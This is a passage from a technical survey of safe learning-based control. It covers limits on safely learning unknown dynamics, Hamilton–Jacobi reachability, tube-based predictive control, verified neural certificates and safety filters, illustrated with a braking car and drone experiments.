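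The same learner can stay safe if it starts at x = 0.6. A zero input would take the state to 0.9, so any input between −0.1 and 0.1 is safe for both signs of b. An input of 0.1 takes the state to 1.0 if b is +1 and to 0.8 if b is −1, so the learner finds out the sign and can then steer the state back to zero. At x = 2/3, the only safe input is zero. The learner learns nothing about b from it, and the state moves to 1, where no input is safe for both signs. If disturbances of up to 0.1 could hide the effect of the test input, the learner would have to start below about 0.53.

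The equivalent in the stopping-car example is a driver who cannot tell the brake from the accelerator. At 20 m/s on a dry road, a driver 25 m from the line must press the right pedal at once to stop in time. At 100 m, the driver can press either pedal lightly to find out which is the brake and still have room to stop.

Schiffer and Janson (2024), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, study the general version of this example, x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t) + w(t), with a and b unknown. The learner tries to keep both the distance from zero and the control effort small, and it must keep the expected next position within limits. If a and b could be any numbers, no input would be safe for all of them once a disturbance had moved the position away from zero. Schiffer and Janson therefore assume that a and b lie in known intervals and that the learner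 starts with a controller that is already safe by a small margin. They argue that this is only slightly more than any safe learner would need, but they know of no work that quantifies exactly how much prior knowledge is necessary.

With that knowledge, and under some technical conditions, a controller can learn safely with a modest increase in control cost. The probability that their algorithm violates the constraint at any point in a run of T steps shrinks faster than 1/T. Its total extra control cost, compared with the best controller from a reference class that knows a and b, grows like T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the disturbances are large enough to occasionally push the state across the permitted range, the extra cost grows only like √T, which is the best possible rate even without a safety constraint. For 10,000 steps, these rates give 464 and 100, before constant factors.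 Large disturbances help because they keep pushing the state towards its limits, where the controller has to change its behaviour to stay safe, and those changes reveal a and b.

A safe starting point may still not be enough for safe learning. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) considers a setting without dynamics. In each round, the learner picks an action and receives a noisy measurement of the constraint at that action, and every action must be safe with high probability. Suppose the constraint requires a weighted sum of the action's components to be at most zero, the weights are unknown, and the only action known to be safe sets every component to zero. That action gives a sum of zero for any weights, so the learner can repeat it indefinitely without learning anything about them.

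Sridharan and Yoo's general result describes this kind of trap as a set of safe actions that the learner understands perfectly, but from which it can infer nothing about any action outside the set. The loss of each action in the set exceeds that of the best safe action by at least some fixed amount. A learner that must stay safe cannot leave the set, so its total excess loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. They prove that, under mild conditions, such a trap exists whenever no way of choosing among the known safe actions yields enough information relative to the loss it incurs.

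Suppose a designer has certified a car only up to 30 km/h. If the class of dynamics allows the brakes to behave in any way above that speed, the car will never go faster, however precisely it measures its braking at lower speeds. To let it go faster, the designer has to assume some connection between braking at 30 km/h and at 35 km/h, as the methods that learn smooth dynamics from a safe starting point do. For example, with a linear constraint and a ball of safe actions around zero, Sridharan and Yoo give an algorithm whose loss grows only like √T, apart from logarithmic factors. Halving the radius of the ball doubles their bound on the loss.

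The difficulty largely disappears if the learner only has to keep the average violation small in the long run. It can then try actions that might be unsafe, as long as the total violation grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

### Exponential sample cost and undecidability

Some linear systems are learnable in principle but not in any reasonable time. Suppose an input of size at most 1 reaches the last variable of a system only through a chain of ten links, each of which passes on half of what it receives. The input then arrives with a size of at most 1/1,024. The learner knows the whole system except whether the last link pushes the variable up or down. Random disturbances of typical size 1 act on that variable too. Averaging n measurements reduces their effect to about 1/√n, so the learner needs about 1,024², or a million, measurements to find the one unknown sign. Each further link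 multiplies that number by four. With 20 links it is about 10¹², which would take about 3,500 years at ten measurements a second.

A stronger input would shorten the wait, but constraints on the earlier variables in the chain may forbid it. If the last variable is unstable, the learner cannot wait that long. A deviation that grows by 1 per cent per step becomes about 20,000 times as large in 1,000 steps.

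This exponential growth in the number of measurements depends on where the disturbances act. If they also act directly on the variable just before the last link, that variable moves much more, so the learner can observe its effect on the last variable, and a few dozen measurements are enough. A designer can sometimes get the same benefit by adding an actuator near the end of the chain.

Complete knowledge of the dynamics does not always make a proof of safety possible either. A piecewise-affine system updates its state with a linear formula plus a constant, and the formula differs between regions of the state space, which makes the system a natural model of contact and switching. Such a system needs only two state variables to simulate any computer program. A program can keep its memory in two stacks of digits, and each stack can be written as the decimal digits of a number between 0 and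 1. Removing the top digit of 0.372 gives 0.72, which is 10 × 0.372 − 3. Putting a 5 on top gives 0.5372, which is 0.372/10 + 0.5. The top digits and the program's current line determine the next operation, and the regions can be arranged so that the position of the state encodes both.

Suppose the forbidden region is the one for the program's final line. The system is then safe exactly when the program never finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it finishes, so no algorithm can decide safety for every piecewise-affine system.

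The theorem is less restrictive in practice, because a designer can still prove a particular system safe by finding a safe set for it. The imitation also needs infinitely many exact digits, and even a tiny disturbance destroys all but the first few. The question is always decidable over a fixed number of steps, because a computer can check every possible sequence of regions, but this can take far too long. Ten regions and 20 steps already give 10²⁰ sequences.

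### What faster sampling and real structure restore

The theorems rule out only a guarantee for the whole class of functions. In the proofs, an adversary constructs f to defeat one particular controller, and an engineer may object that real machines do not arise that way. A controller may work on every machine its designer meets and still fail on some zigzag function that describes no real machine.

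When the unknown part of the dynamics is random, the limits depend on how often it changes. Guo considers a system that multiplies its state by A₁ or A₂ at each step before adding the input and a disturbance. The factor switches with probability p per step, and the controller cannot observe which one applies. A controller can keep the mean square of the state bounded if and only if (A₂ − A₁)²·p·(1 − p) is below 1. If the factor switches half the time, A₁ and A₂ must differ by less than 2. If it switches once in 100 steps on average, they can differ by as much as 10, because the controller usually has time to find out which one applies.

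The fixed sampling rate is an even more important premise. L measures growth per step, so measuring more often reduces it. For a continuous-time system dx/dt = f(x) + u with |f(x)| ≤ L|x| + c, where L is now a rate per second and the state is measured every h seconds, Guo reports that a controller exists if L·h is below log 4, or about 1.39, and that none exists if L·h is above 7.53. Guo's survey does not settle the cases in between. At ten measurements a second, a controller therefore exists for any L below about 13.9 per second, which allows an uncontrolled state to double every twentieth of a second. At 1,000 measurements a second, the limit on L is a hundred times higher. Li and Guo point out that the difficulty returns when the hardware dictates the sampling rate.

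Faster sampling should also help systems with many variables, since it brings the growth factor per step closer to 1 and Liu's threshold is above 1 in every dimension. A gap that doubles every second grows by 7 per cent per step at ten steps a second and by 0.7 per cent at 100. But it is unclear how fast the sampling must be, because Liu's explicit lower bound on the threshold for 100 variables exceeds 1 by less than 10⁻³⁰.

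Some of the impossibility comes from the discrete-time model itself. Liu applies the limit on unknown exponents to a hydraulic damper, whose force grows as a power of speed. When the exponent and the coefficient are both uncertain, no controller can stabilise the model for exponents of about 2.6 and above. A real damper only removes energy, but the model holds the damping force constant for a whole sampling period. At high enough speed, that force sends the body back faster than it came, and the model diverges. Xie and Guo note that when dynamics grow faster than linearly, globally stable adaptive control is possible in continuous time but in general not in discrete time.

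Physics usually supplies structure as well. If the dynamics are linear with unknown parameters, a well-developed theory of adaptive control applies, and the thresholds above do not. A drone's twelve state variables obey the equations of rigid-body motion, so the controller has to learn only a few numbers and some aerodynamic effects rather than an arbitrary function of twelve variables. In the stopping-car example, two cars whose speeds differ by 1 m/s keep that difference if nobody touches the pedals, so L is 1, below every threshold in the table.

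The other assumptions make control easier. The controller measures the state exactly and has a separate input for every state variable, each with a known effect. Real machines often have fewer inputs than state variables, and their sensors are noisy.

Faster sampling cannot replace prior knowledge. In the example with the unknown sign, the learner can identify b safely only if the state starts below 2/3. If the learner acted ten times as often, the state would grow by about 4 per cent per step instead of 50 per cent and could start anywhere below 0.96, but at x = 1 the learner would still have to know the sign of b before it acted.

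## Worst-case guarantees from a known or bounded model

If the designer has a formula for the dynamics and a limit on every disturbance, a computer can work out the states from which the system can stay safe forever. The resulting guarantee is at Level III, meaning that no violation occurs at any time for any disturbance within the limits. The computing time grows very fast with the number of state variables, and the guarantee becomes more conservative as the range of dynamics it has to cover widens.

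### The game between control and disturbance

The most general way to calculate a safe set is Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) presents it as a game. One player chooses the control input and tries to keep the system out of the forbidden states, while the other chooses the disturbance, such as wind, and tries to push it in. In the paper's aviation example, the players are two aircraft, and the forbidden states are those with less than five miles between them. If the control player can win from a given state, that state is safe under any disturbance within the limits, because the opponent already chooses the worst one at every moment.

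*Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) states that the disturbance may react to the control applied so far but cannot anticipate future inputs. This rule gives the disturbance player an advantage. Real wind does not react to the pilot, but a worst-case guarantee has to cover the worst possible gust for whatever the pilot does.

A game with only a win or a loss is awkward to compute, so the method gives each run a score. Let l(x) be a function that is negative exactly in the forbidden states. For the stopping car, l is the distance d to the line. The score of a run is the lowest value l reaches during it. The value function V(x) is the score from state x when both players play perfectly, and x is safe if V(x) is zero or more.

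The computation works backwards from the end of the run. With no steps left, V₀(x) = l(x). Each update then adds one step:

V_{j+1}(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of min over w of V_j(f(x, u, w)) }

The inner minimum is taken after the control is fixed, so the disturbance can be chosen in response to the control. V_j(x) is therefore the margin that the best control can guarantee over the next j steps.

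In one example, the car is 20 m from the line and moving at 20 m/s on a dry road without disturbances, and V₀ is 20. One step of full braking carries the car 1.96 m, so V₁ is 18.04. V₁₃ is 0.76 and V₁₄ is −0.16, so the fourteenth update is the first to classify the state as unsafe. V₂₅ is −5, and later updates leave it unchanged because the car stops after 2.5 seconds, 5 m past the line. For every state, V settles at d − v²/(2a), and the states where this is zero form the boundary of the largest safe set.

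The guarantee covers only the next j steps until the function has converged, and all future times once it has, as *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (2019) explains. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) adds that the set found this way contains every control-invariant set that satisfies the constraint, so no other method can be less conservative for the same model. The computation also produces a controller, which applies the input that attains the maximum in each state.

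In continuous time the update becomes a partial differential equation, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation. Its central term is the maximum over u of the minimum over w of ∇V · f(x, u, w), where the dot product is the rate at which V changes along the motion. Bansal and colleagues assume that f is bounded, continuous and Lipschitz in the state. Any nonlinear f that meets these conditions is allowed, but the designer has to know it.

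### What the grid costs

A computer cannot store V for infinitely many states, so it usually stores V on a grid and updates every cell in turn. This is what 100 points per axis cost if each cell takes four bytes and the computer updates a billion cells a second:

| State variables | Example | Cells | Memory | Time per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The stopping car | 10⁴ | 40 kilobytes | 10 microseconds |
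| 3 | A car steering at fixed speed | 10⁶ | 4 megabytes | 1 millisecond |
| 6 | A drone moving in a vertical plane | 10¹² | 4 terabytes | 17 minutes |
| 12 | A quadrotor in three dimensions | 10²⁴ | 4 trillion terabytes | 32 million years |

*From Space to Time* (2025) calls grid methods unsuitable for systems with more than five or six state variables. A coarser grid reduces the computation but is less accurate. If the car's speed runs from 0 to 30 m/s, a grid with 100 speeds spaces them 0.3 m/s apart. Near 20 m/s, that difference changes the stopping distance by about 0.8 m. With ten speeds, the gap is 3.3 m/s and the stopping distance changes by 9 m. A designer who wants a proof has to add a margin for this error.

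Bansal and colleagues describe a technique that avoids the large grid by splitting the dynamics into overlapping subsystems. For suitable systems, it still gives the exact answer. It has handled a quadrotor model with ten state variables that is valid near hover. Splitting ten variables into groups of four, four and two, for example, cuts the grid from 10²⁰ cells to about 200 million. If the variables do not separate cleanly, the designer can treat a variable from one group as a disturbance in another, which preserves the guarantee but shrinks the safe set. For linear systems, another formula gives V at a single state by solving an optimisation problem, without a grid.

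### What a wider class costs the car

If the designer knows only that the deceleration limit a lies in some interval, the disturbance player gets to choose it. The worst choice is always the lowest value:

| Deceleration the road may allow | Distance needed from 20 m/s | The same, with gusts of up to 1 m/s² | Top safe speed 50 m from the line, no gusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 8 m/s² | 25 m | 28.6 m | 28.3 m/s |
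| 4 to 8 m/s² | 50 m | 66.7 m | 20 m/s |
| 2 to 8 m/s² | 100 m | 200 m | 14.1 m/s |

The guarantee is at Level III in every row, and the upper end of the interval makes no difference. Uncertainties also compound, so the same gust adds 3.6 m to the stopping distance on the road with known grip but 100 m when the grip may be as low as 2 m/s².

The game can also make the controller too cautious, because it lets the grip change at every step, while on a real road the grip may be nearly constant. Suppose a car designed for grip between 4 and 8 m/s² brakes hard at 50 m and measures 8 m/s². If the grip were constant, the car could release the brake and carry on to 25 m. In the game, the grip may drop to 4 m/s² a moment later, so the measurement doesn't help. To use it, the designer has to assume a limit on how quickly grip can change.

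The classical method is also conservative because it treats every constraint as absolute. Mballo, Lee and Tomlin (2025), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems*, keep the hard constraints but allow the system to violate a soft one for up to Q seconds in total. The system must also reach a target, such as a runway, and meet all these requirements under the worst disturbance.

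For the car, suppose the last 50 m before the line have a soft speed limit of 15 m/s. A car that enters this stretch at 20 m/s breaks the limit immediately, so the classical analysis rejects that state. Full braking slows the car to 15 m/s in about 0.6 seconds if the road is certain to allow 8 m/s², but can take 1.25 seconds if the road may allow only 4 m/s². With Q set to one second, the state is acceptable under the narrow assumption but not the wide one.

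Mballo and colleagues track the remaining budget as an extra state variable, which multiplies the computation by 100 on the grid above. The budget runs down only during violations, so its dynamics jump at the edge of the constraint, which the standard theory does not allow. They therefore approximate the value function with a family of Lipschitz functions. They prove that a budget of zero recovers the classical set.

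### Planning inside a tube

Predictive control avoids computing the whole safe set. At each step, the controller plans a sequence of inputs over a fixed horizon, applies the first one, measures the new state and plans again. In the tube-based version, the plan ignores disturbances, and a simple feedback rule pulls the real system back towards this nominal plan. The designer calculates how far disturbances can still push the system from the plan, and these possible deviations form a tube around it. Keeping the plan clear of every constraint by the width of the tube, which control engineers call constraint tightening, ensures that the real system satisfies the original constraints.

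Suppose the car has a known grip of 8 m/s² and gusts of up to 1 m/s². Let the feedback rule add 5 m/s² of braking for every 1 m/s by which the car is faster than planned. The speed error e then follows

e(k+1) = 0.5 · e(k) − 0.1 · w(k)

If e starts at zero, it never exceeds 0.2 m/s, because 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.2. The feedback may need 5 × 0.2 = 1 m/s² of braking, so the plan can use only 7 of the 8 m/s² available. A planned stop from 20 m/s then takes 28.6 m and 2.9 seconds. In that time the speed error can add almost 0.6 m of travel, so the plan has to end 0.6 m before the line. The car therefore needs 29.2 m, compared with 28.6 m for the exact solution of the game.

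Accepting the extra 0.6 m greatly reduces computation, because the optimiser handles one trajectory at a time instead of every state. But the calculation was easy only because the error follows a linear formula. For a strongly nonlinear machine, a tube that provably contains every deviation is harder to find and often wider. Bansal and colleagues describe FaSTrack, which combines the two approaches by having a planner use a simplified model and a reachability game compute the largest tracking error. In their example, a quadrotor model with ten state variables follows such a plan.

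A plan that keeps a car safe for two seconds is no use if the car is then going too fast to stop, so designers require the plan to end in a safe set that the controller can keep the car in. After one step, the rest of the old plan plus one more step inside that set is again a valid plan, so the optimiser always has a solution. This property is called recursive feasibility, and with disturbances it also depends on tightening the constraints correctly.

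The parked states are the simplest safe set to end in, but requiring every plan to end there limits the car's speed. With a horizon of 20 steps and 7 m/s² of planned braking, the controller can find no valid plan above 14 m/s. Driving at 20 m/s requires a horizon of 29 steps. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026) notes that small safe sets have this drawback and that larger ones are generally intractable to compute exactly for nonlinear systems. Even an approximation that lies inside the largest safe set may not be control-invariant. For example, the state "60 m away at 20 m/s" is safe, but a set containing only that state is not control-invariant, because the car leaves it at the next step.

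### Certificates for neural controllers

A certificate is a function whose properties a computer can check, so the designer can obtain it by any means, including a guess. A barrier function h is positive inside the proposed safe set and zero on its boundary. In continuous time, the condition is

dh/dt ≥ −α · h

for some constant α > 0. The value of h may fall quickly while it is large, but it may not fall at all once it reaches zero, so the system cannot leave the set.

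For the car on a dry road, h = d − v²/16 works, and its rate of change is −v · (1 − u/8). With α equal to 1 per second, a car travelling at 20 m/s does not need to brake when it is 50 m from the line. The minimum braking is 2 m/s² at 40 m, 6 m/s² at 30 m, and the full 8 m/s² at 25 m. A safety filter can enforce the same inequality on a learning agent while it runs.

A Lyapunov function V certifies stability in a similar way. (In control theory, V also denotes the value function.) The Lyapunov function is zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else, and it decreases at every step under the given controller. If these conditions hold throughout the set of states where V is below some level ρ, the system cannot leave that set. If the set also satisfies the constraints, the controller is both safe and stable from every state in it. To be useful, a certificate must cover a large enough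 part of the region of attraction, which is the set of all states from which the system settles at the resting point.

Researchers now often train two neural networks together, one as the controller and one as the certificate. The training program samples states and penalises the networks wherever one of the certificate's conditions fails. It then searches for counterexamples by following the gradient towards worse violations, adds them to the data and trains again. When the search finds no more counterexamples, a separate program called a verifier tries to prove that the conditions hold for every state in the region.

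The counterexample search and the formal proof catch errors that test runs miss. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained networks to balance a pole on a cart. Without the counterexample stage, every controller passed a test on sampled runs, but none of the certificates passed formal verification. With both stages, all of the certificates passed. Without the initial stage, no network passed even the test on sampled runs.

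### How a verifier covers every state

The verifier has to prove that F(x) > 0 over a whole box of states, where F combines the dynamics, the controller and the certificate. Suppose F(x) = 1 + x² − x for x between 0 and 2. A crude method bounds each term separately. Since x² is at least 0 and −x is at least −2, F is at least −1, which is too weak to prove F > 0. If the verifier cuts the interval into four equal parts and applies the same method to each, the lower bounds are 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.25. These are all positive, so F is positive on the whole interval.

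Cutting every axis into four gives about 17 million boxes in twelve dimensions, so good verifiers try to make fewer cuts. α,β-CROWN, a widely used verifier for neural networks, replaces each nonlinear operation with straight-line bounds. In the example, x² is never less than x − 0.25. Substituting this bound cancels the two x terms and gives F ≥ 0.75 on the whole interval without any cuts. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* how the program passes such bounds backwards through a network and splits only the boxes that remain undecided. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. The program returns "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown".

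Disturbances enter the proof as extra inputs. One condition in the 2026 tutorial by Li and colleagues requires the next value of V to be at most (1 − κ) · V(x) + ψ(w), where ψ measures the effect of the disturbance. If κ = 0.1 and ψ never exceeds 0.1, a state with V = 1 has a next value of at most 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. The state therefore stays in the set where V is at most 1, for any sequence of disturbances within that limit. But the verifier has to search over x and w together, so each disturbance variable adds a dimension to the search.

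Other methods reduce what must be verified. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses networks whose structure guarantees positive values away from the resting point, so this condition needs no proof. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) removes the separate verification step. Its loss function covers whole sets of states, so the certificate is valid once training converges. However, convergence is not guaranteed. With the simplest network, training never produced a valid certificate for one nonpolynomial system within 10,000 passes.

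### How far the proofs reach

The 2025 experiments by Li and colleagues assume exact dynamics and no disturbance. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, add a disturbance with a known bound that may depend on the state. Showing that V decreases is the slowest part of their proof, and the table gives its time for their smallest networks.

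| Source | System | State variables | What the verifier proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (2025) | Pendulum | 2 | Every run from the region ends up close to the resting point | 4 seconds |
| Li and colleagues (2025) | Cart and pole | 4 | The same | 21 hours |
| Li and colleagues (2025) | Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | Runs never leave the region | 58 hours |
| Wei and colleagues | Pendulum | 2 | V decreases despite the disturbance | 0.7 seconds |
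| Wei and colleagues | Cart and pole | 4 | The same | 13 seconds |
| Wei and colleagues | Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | The same | 8 minutes |
| Wei and colleagues | Robot arm | 8 | The same | 9.5 hours |

The two groups used different regions and networks, so their times do not show which verifier is faster. In Wei and colleagues' results, each variable beyond four multiplies the time by roughly six to eight. This growth is much slower than the grid's factor of 100, but it is still exponential. At a factor of eight, verifying a system with twelve variables would take more than four years.

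The certified regions have grown much larger. Li and colleagues compared theirs with those from the Lyapunov-stable neural control of Yang and colleagues (2024), an earlier method for discrete-time models that also used α,β-CROWN. The region's average area rose from 71 to 2,947 for a pendulum with a strong motor, and its volume rose from 2.3 to 6,600,000 for the drone in a vertical plane. The drone's volume grew so much because it is measured in six dimensions, and the new region is about twelve times as wide in each. A search found no counterexample in that region, but the verifier could prove only that runs never leave a certain region, not that they settle.

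Wei and colleagues report that their certificates for the pendulum cover 72 to 75 per cent of the states they considered, compared with 29 per cent for a neural method from 2019 and 23 per cent for a standard linear design. The task is fairly easy because the motor can exert 15 newton-metres and gravity at most 9.81, so the motor can lift the pendulum from any angle.

*Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (2026) reports that earlier neural Lyapunov functions with exact verification reached six to twelve state variables. Twelve is hard to reach for large regions in continuous time, where the verifier must also bound the certificate's gradient. For a twelve-variable quadrotor, Li and colleagues often still found counterexamples after long training. More than a million sampled runs all converged, which is good evidence that the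 controller usually works but not a worst-case guarantee.

*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) handles systems with up to ten variables by proving a different property, contraction, which means that any two runs under the controller draw closer together. The verified region for its quadrotor extends 10 m either side of the origin along each axis and allows tilts of up to 22.5 degrees. Some simulated runs left this region and returned. The controller behaved well outside it, but the proof did not cover that part of the flight.

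### Which system the proof is about

A guarantee derived from a model covers only that model. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark in which verifiers must prove the stability of a drone moving in a vertical plane. The benchmark replaces the drone's equations with a small neural network trained to approximate them, so verifiers don't have to handle sines and cosines. A successful proof therefore holds for the network. To extend it to the drone, a designer would have to bound the network's error over the whole region the proof covers and include that error as a disturbance.

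The same goes for the pendulum of Wei and colleagues, which weighs exactly 1 kg. Their disturbance bound allows for a small periodic torque and some friction. If the real pendulum is 10 per cent heavier, the proof does not apply unless the bound is large enough to cover the difference.

A designer can also widen the class of dynamics explicitly. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) trains the controller and the Lyapunov function over a range of model parameters as well as states, and searches for combinations of parameters and states that violate the conditions. For the car, grip would become a third variable beside distance and speed. Wei and colleagues note that if the dynamics depend linearly on the unknown parameter, the verifier needs to check only the ends of the parameter's range. Otherwise it has to search over the parameter as it would another state variable. A broader class of dynamics can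 therefore require more computing time as well as the extra metres of stopping distance.

### Larger systems without a proof

*DeepReach* (2020) treats the same game between control and disturbance without a grid, by training a neural network to satisfy the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation at sampled states and times. Its memory use depends on the size of the network, and a network with a million weights takes about as much memory as a three-dimensional grid. According to Lunardi and colleagues, a related method that learns barrier functions has handled up to 16 state variables.

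Lunardi and colleagues also state that none of these learned sets comes with a formal guarantee. A network can satisfy the equation closely at almost every sampled point and still put the boundary in the wrong place somewhere else. If the learned value function for the car is 1 m too optimistic at 20 m/s, it classifies 24 m as safe when the car needs 25 m to stop, and the car crosses the line at 4 m/s. Test runs can bound how often such errors occur, which gives a statistical guarantee instead of a worst-case one.

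Learned sets can still make a controller safer. Lunardi and colleagues used them in predictive control of a six-joint robot arm with twelve state variables. Their controllers apply the safe-set constraint at several points along the plan instead of only at the end, and the arm carries out a prepared stop if the controller can't find a new plan. In simulation, these controllers produced fewer constraint violations than existing methods, with similar tracking accuracy and computing time. The stop is provably safe only if the learned set lies inside a suitable control-invariant set, which nobody can yet check exactly for a system of this size.

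## Safety filters that accept any learning agent

A verifier's proof covers only the network weights it checked. An agent that keeps learning would need a new proof after every update, and some of the proofs in the previous section took more than two days. A safety filter avoids this by checking each action instead of the controller. The agent proposes an action at every step, and the filter passes it on if it is provably safe and changes it otherwise.

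Suppose the designer has a safe set S for a class of dynamics. In a state x in S, an input u is safe if the next state f(x, u, w) lies in S for every disturbance w within its limits. At least one such input always exists, because S is control-invariant. A filter that applies only safe inputs therefore keeps the system in S, whatever the agent proposes. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves this for any sequence of policies produced by any reinforcement learning algorithm during training. The proof uses no property of the agent, so it would also hold for an agent that chose inputs at random. But the filter uses f and the limits on w at every step, so the guarantee depends entirely on the model.

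### How filters decide

Filters differ mainly in how they represent the safe set. The formulas here leave out disturbances.

A reachability filter uses the value function V from the game between control and disturbance. While V(x) > 0, the filter passes the agent's input through unchanged. At V(x) = 0, the boundary of the largest safe set, it switches to the input that raises V fastest under the worst-case disturbance. In continuous time this is enough, because the state cannot leave the set without crossing the boundary. But a car moving at 20 m/s travels 2 m between checks if its filter checks the state ten times a second, so the filter has to predict the state one step ahead or act 2 m early.

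A barrier filter limits how fast a barrier function b may fall. Schoellig and colleagues write it as a small optimisation that changes the agent's input u_des as little as possible:

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² over u, subject to b(f(x, u)) − b(x) ≥ −α(b(x))

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0 that never exceeds its argument. For example, if α(b) = 0.1·b, then b can decrease by at most a tenth per step, so it can never become negative.

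A predictive safety filter plans T steps ahead:

minimise ‖u₀ − u_des‖² over u₀, …, u_{T−1}, subject to x₀ = x, x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i), c(x_i, u_i) ≤ 0 for every i from 0 to T − 1, and x_T in S_f

The terminal set S_f is a small safe set, such as the parked states, with a known controller. Only the first input appears in the objective, and the remaining inputs form a backup plan. The agent's action passes unchanged whenever some backup plan can follow it.

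Shielding replaces this optimisation with a simulation. The designer fixes a backup policy, which for the car is full braking. At each step the shield simulates the agent's action followed by the backup policy. If the simulated run reaches S_f without a violation, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over.

| Filter | Work beforehand | Work at each step | States it can certify |
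|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | V on a grid, at a cost exponential in the number of state variables | Look up V | The largest safe set for the model |
| Barrier function | Find a valid b, for which no general recipe exists | Optimise one input | Usually fewer |
| Predictive | Find a small terminal set and its controller | Optimise T inputs | Those from which some T-step plan reaches S_f |
| Shield | Choose a backup policy and a terminal set | Simulate one run | Those from which the backup policy itself reaches S_f |

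### One filtered step for the car

The car is 30 m from the line at 20 m/s, on a road known to allow 8 m/s², and the agent requests no braking. The barrier function b = d − v²/16 equals 5, so with α(b) = 0.1·b its next value must be at least 4.5. Braking at u for one step brings the speed to 20 − 0.1u and the distance to 28 + 0.005u, which gives

b = 3 + 0.255u − 0.000625u²

The smallest u that satisfies the condition is 5.97 m/s², and the filter applies it. A request for 7 m/s² would have passed unchanged.

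A predictive filter with the parked states as its terminal set would let the car coast. One step later the car would be 28 m from the line and could still stop in 25 m. The plan needs a horizon of 26 steps, one for coasting and 25 for braking. At 26.5 m from the line, coasting would leave only 24.5 m, so the filter would have to brake at about 2 m/s². A shield in the same position would apply the full 8 m/s², because it can choose only between the agent's action and the backup policy. The barrier filter intervenes earliest but spreads the braking over a longer stretch of road.

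### A filter that monitors its own model

*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) puts an arbitrary learning agent inside a reachability filter and adds a test of the model. The dynamics are dx/dt = f(x, u, d(x)), where f is known and d (here not the car's distance) collects everything f leaves out, such as unusual airflow near the floor. The paper assumes that d is Lipschitz, and the filter needs a set D(x) that contains d(x) at every state.

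The system estimates D(x) from flight data. The difference between each measured acceleration and the model's prediction is a noisy sample of d. A Gaussian process uses these samples to estimate d at every state, and D(x) is the 95 per cent interval around that estimate. Solving the reachability game with disturbances limited to D(x) then gives V and a safe policy.

The new solution takes seconds or longer to compute, and the drone keeps collecting data in the meantime. The filter therefore also tracks λ(x), the probability that d(x) lies in D(x) given all the measurements so far. It accepts the agent's input only if V(x) > 0 and λ(x) is above a threshold. Otherwise, the safe policy takes over.

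For the car, suppose the model's error in deceleration has an estimated mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². D then runs from −0.98 to 0.98 m/s². If new measurements shift the mean to 0.8 m/s² without changing the standard deviation, λ falls from 95 to 64 per cent. With a threshold of 80 per cent, the car would brake even though V still indicates a safety margin.

Early braking helps because the safe set contains smaller safe sets, such as the states from which the car can stop at least 5 m short of the line. Fisac and colleagues prove that the safe policy keeps the system inside such a set if D is correct along that set's boundary, even if D is wrong closer to the wall. But computing the probability that D is correct along a whole boundary is hard, and the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 points at once, so the experiments used λ at the current state alone.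 This guarantees only that the safe policy keeps V from falling at that moment, with probability at least λ, which is much weaker than a guarantee for a whole flight.

Fisac and colleagues tested the method on small quadrotors that had to stay between the floor and a height of 2.8 m. A motion-capture system measured the model's two state variables, height and vertical speed. In the first test the agent's weights all started at zero, so its first action was to let the drone fall. The filter commanded full thrust, and the drone hovered just above the ground. The filter kept interrupting the agent until about 40 seconds into the flight, when the agent made the drone climb. By 60 seconds the drone was roughly following a path that alternated between 1.5 m and 0.1 m, and it never crashed.

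In the second test the system recomputed its safe set after 10 seconds of flight, but with so little data the new set was too large. The drone soon measured disturbances near the edge of D, and λ fell. The safe policy then kept the drone away from the floor until the system had computed a better set from 20 seconds of data.

For the last test, the researchers switched on a fan whose airflow was strongest near the ground. The drone hit the ground repeatedly without the check on λ, but with it, the drone retreated and stayed out of the disturbed region for the rest of the flight. The fan suited the method because its effect grew gradually as the drone descended, so the first measurements gave a warning. The car would get no such warning from a sheet of ice with a sharp edge, which would also violate the assumption that d is Lipschitz.

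### When a correct filter is not enough

Even if the filter's mathematics is correct, the system is safe only if several conditions outside the mathematics also hold. The fan test shows what happens when the model is wrong. In a subtler case, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig flew a small drone with a predictive filter (*Safety Filtering While Training*, 2024). The largest one-step prediction error they measured was 0.127, but there were many outliers, so they set the filter's error bound at the mean plus three standard deviations, or 0.052. The proof does not cover steps with errors above that bound, some of which they had already measured.

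The filter also needs an accurate estimate of the state. If the car's distance sensor reads 2 m too long, a filter that brakes at the last moment starts braking 23 m from the line instead of 25 m, and the car crosses the line at 5.7 m/s. Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Gameplay Filters*, note that a designer can handle moderate errors by enlarging the forbidden region and the disturbance limits. For the car, moving the line back by 2 m is enough. No such margin helps if a bend hides the wall from the sensor.

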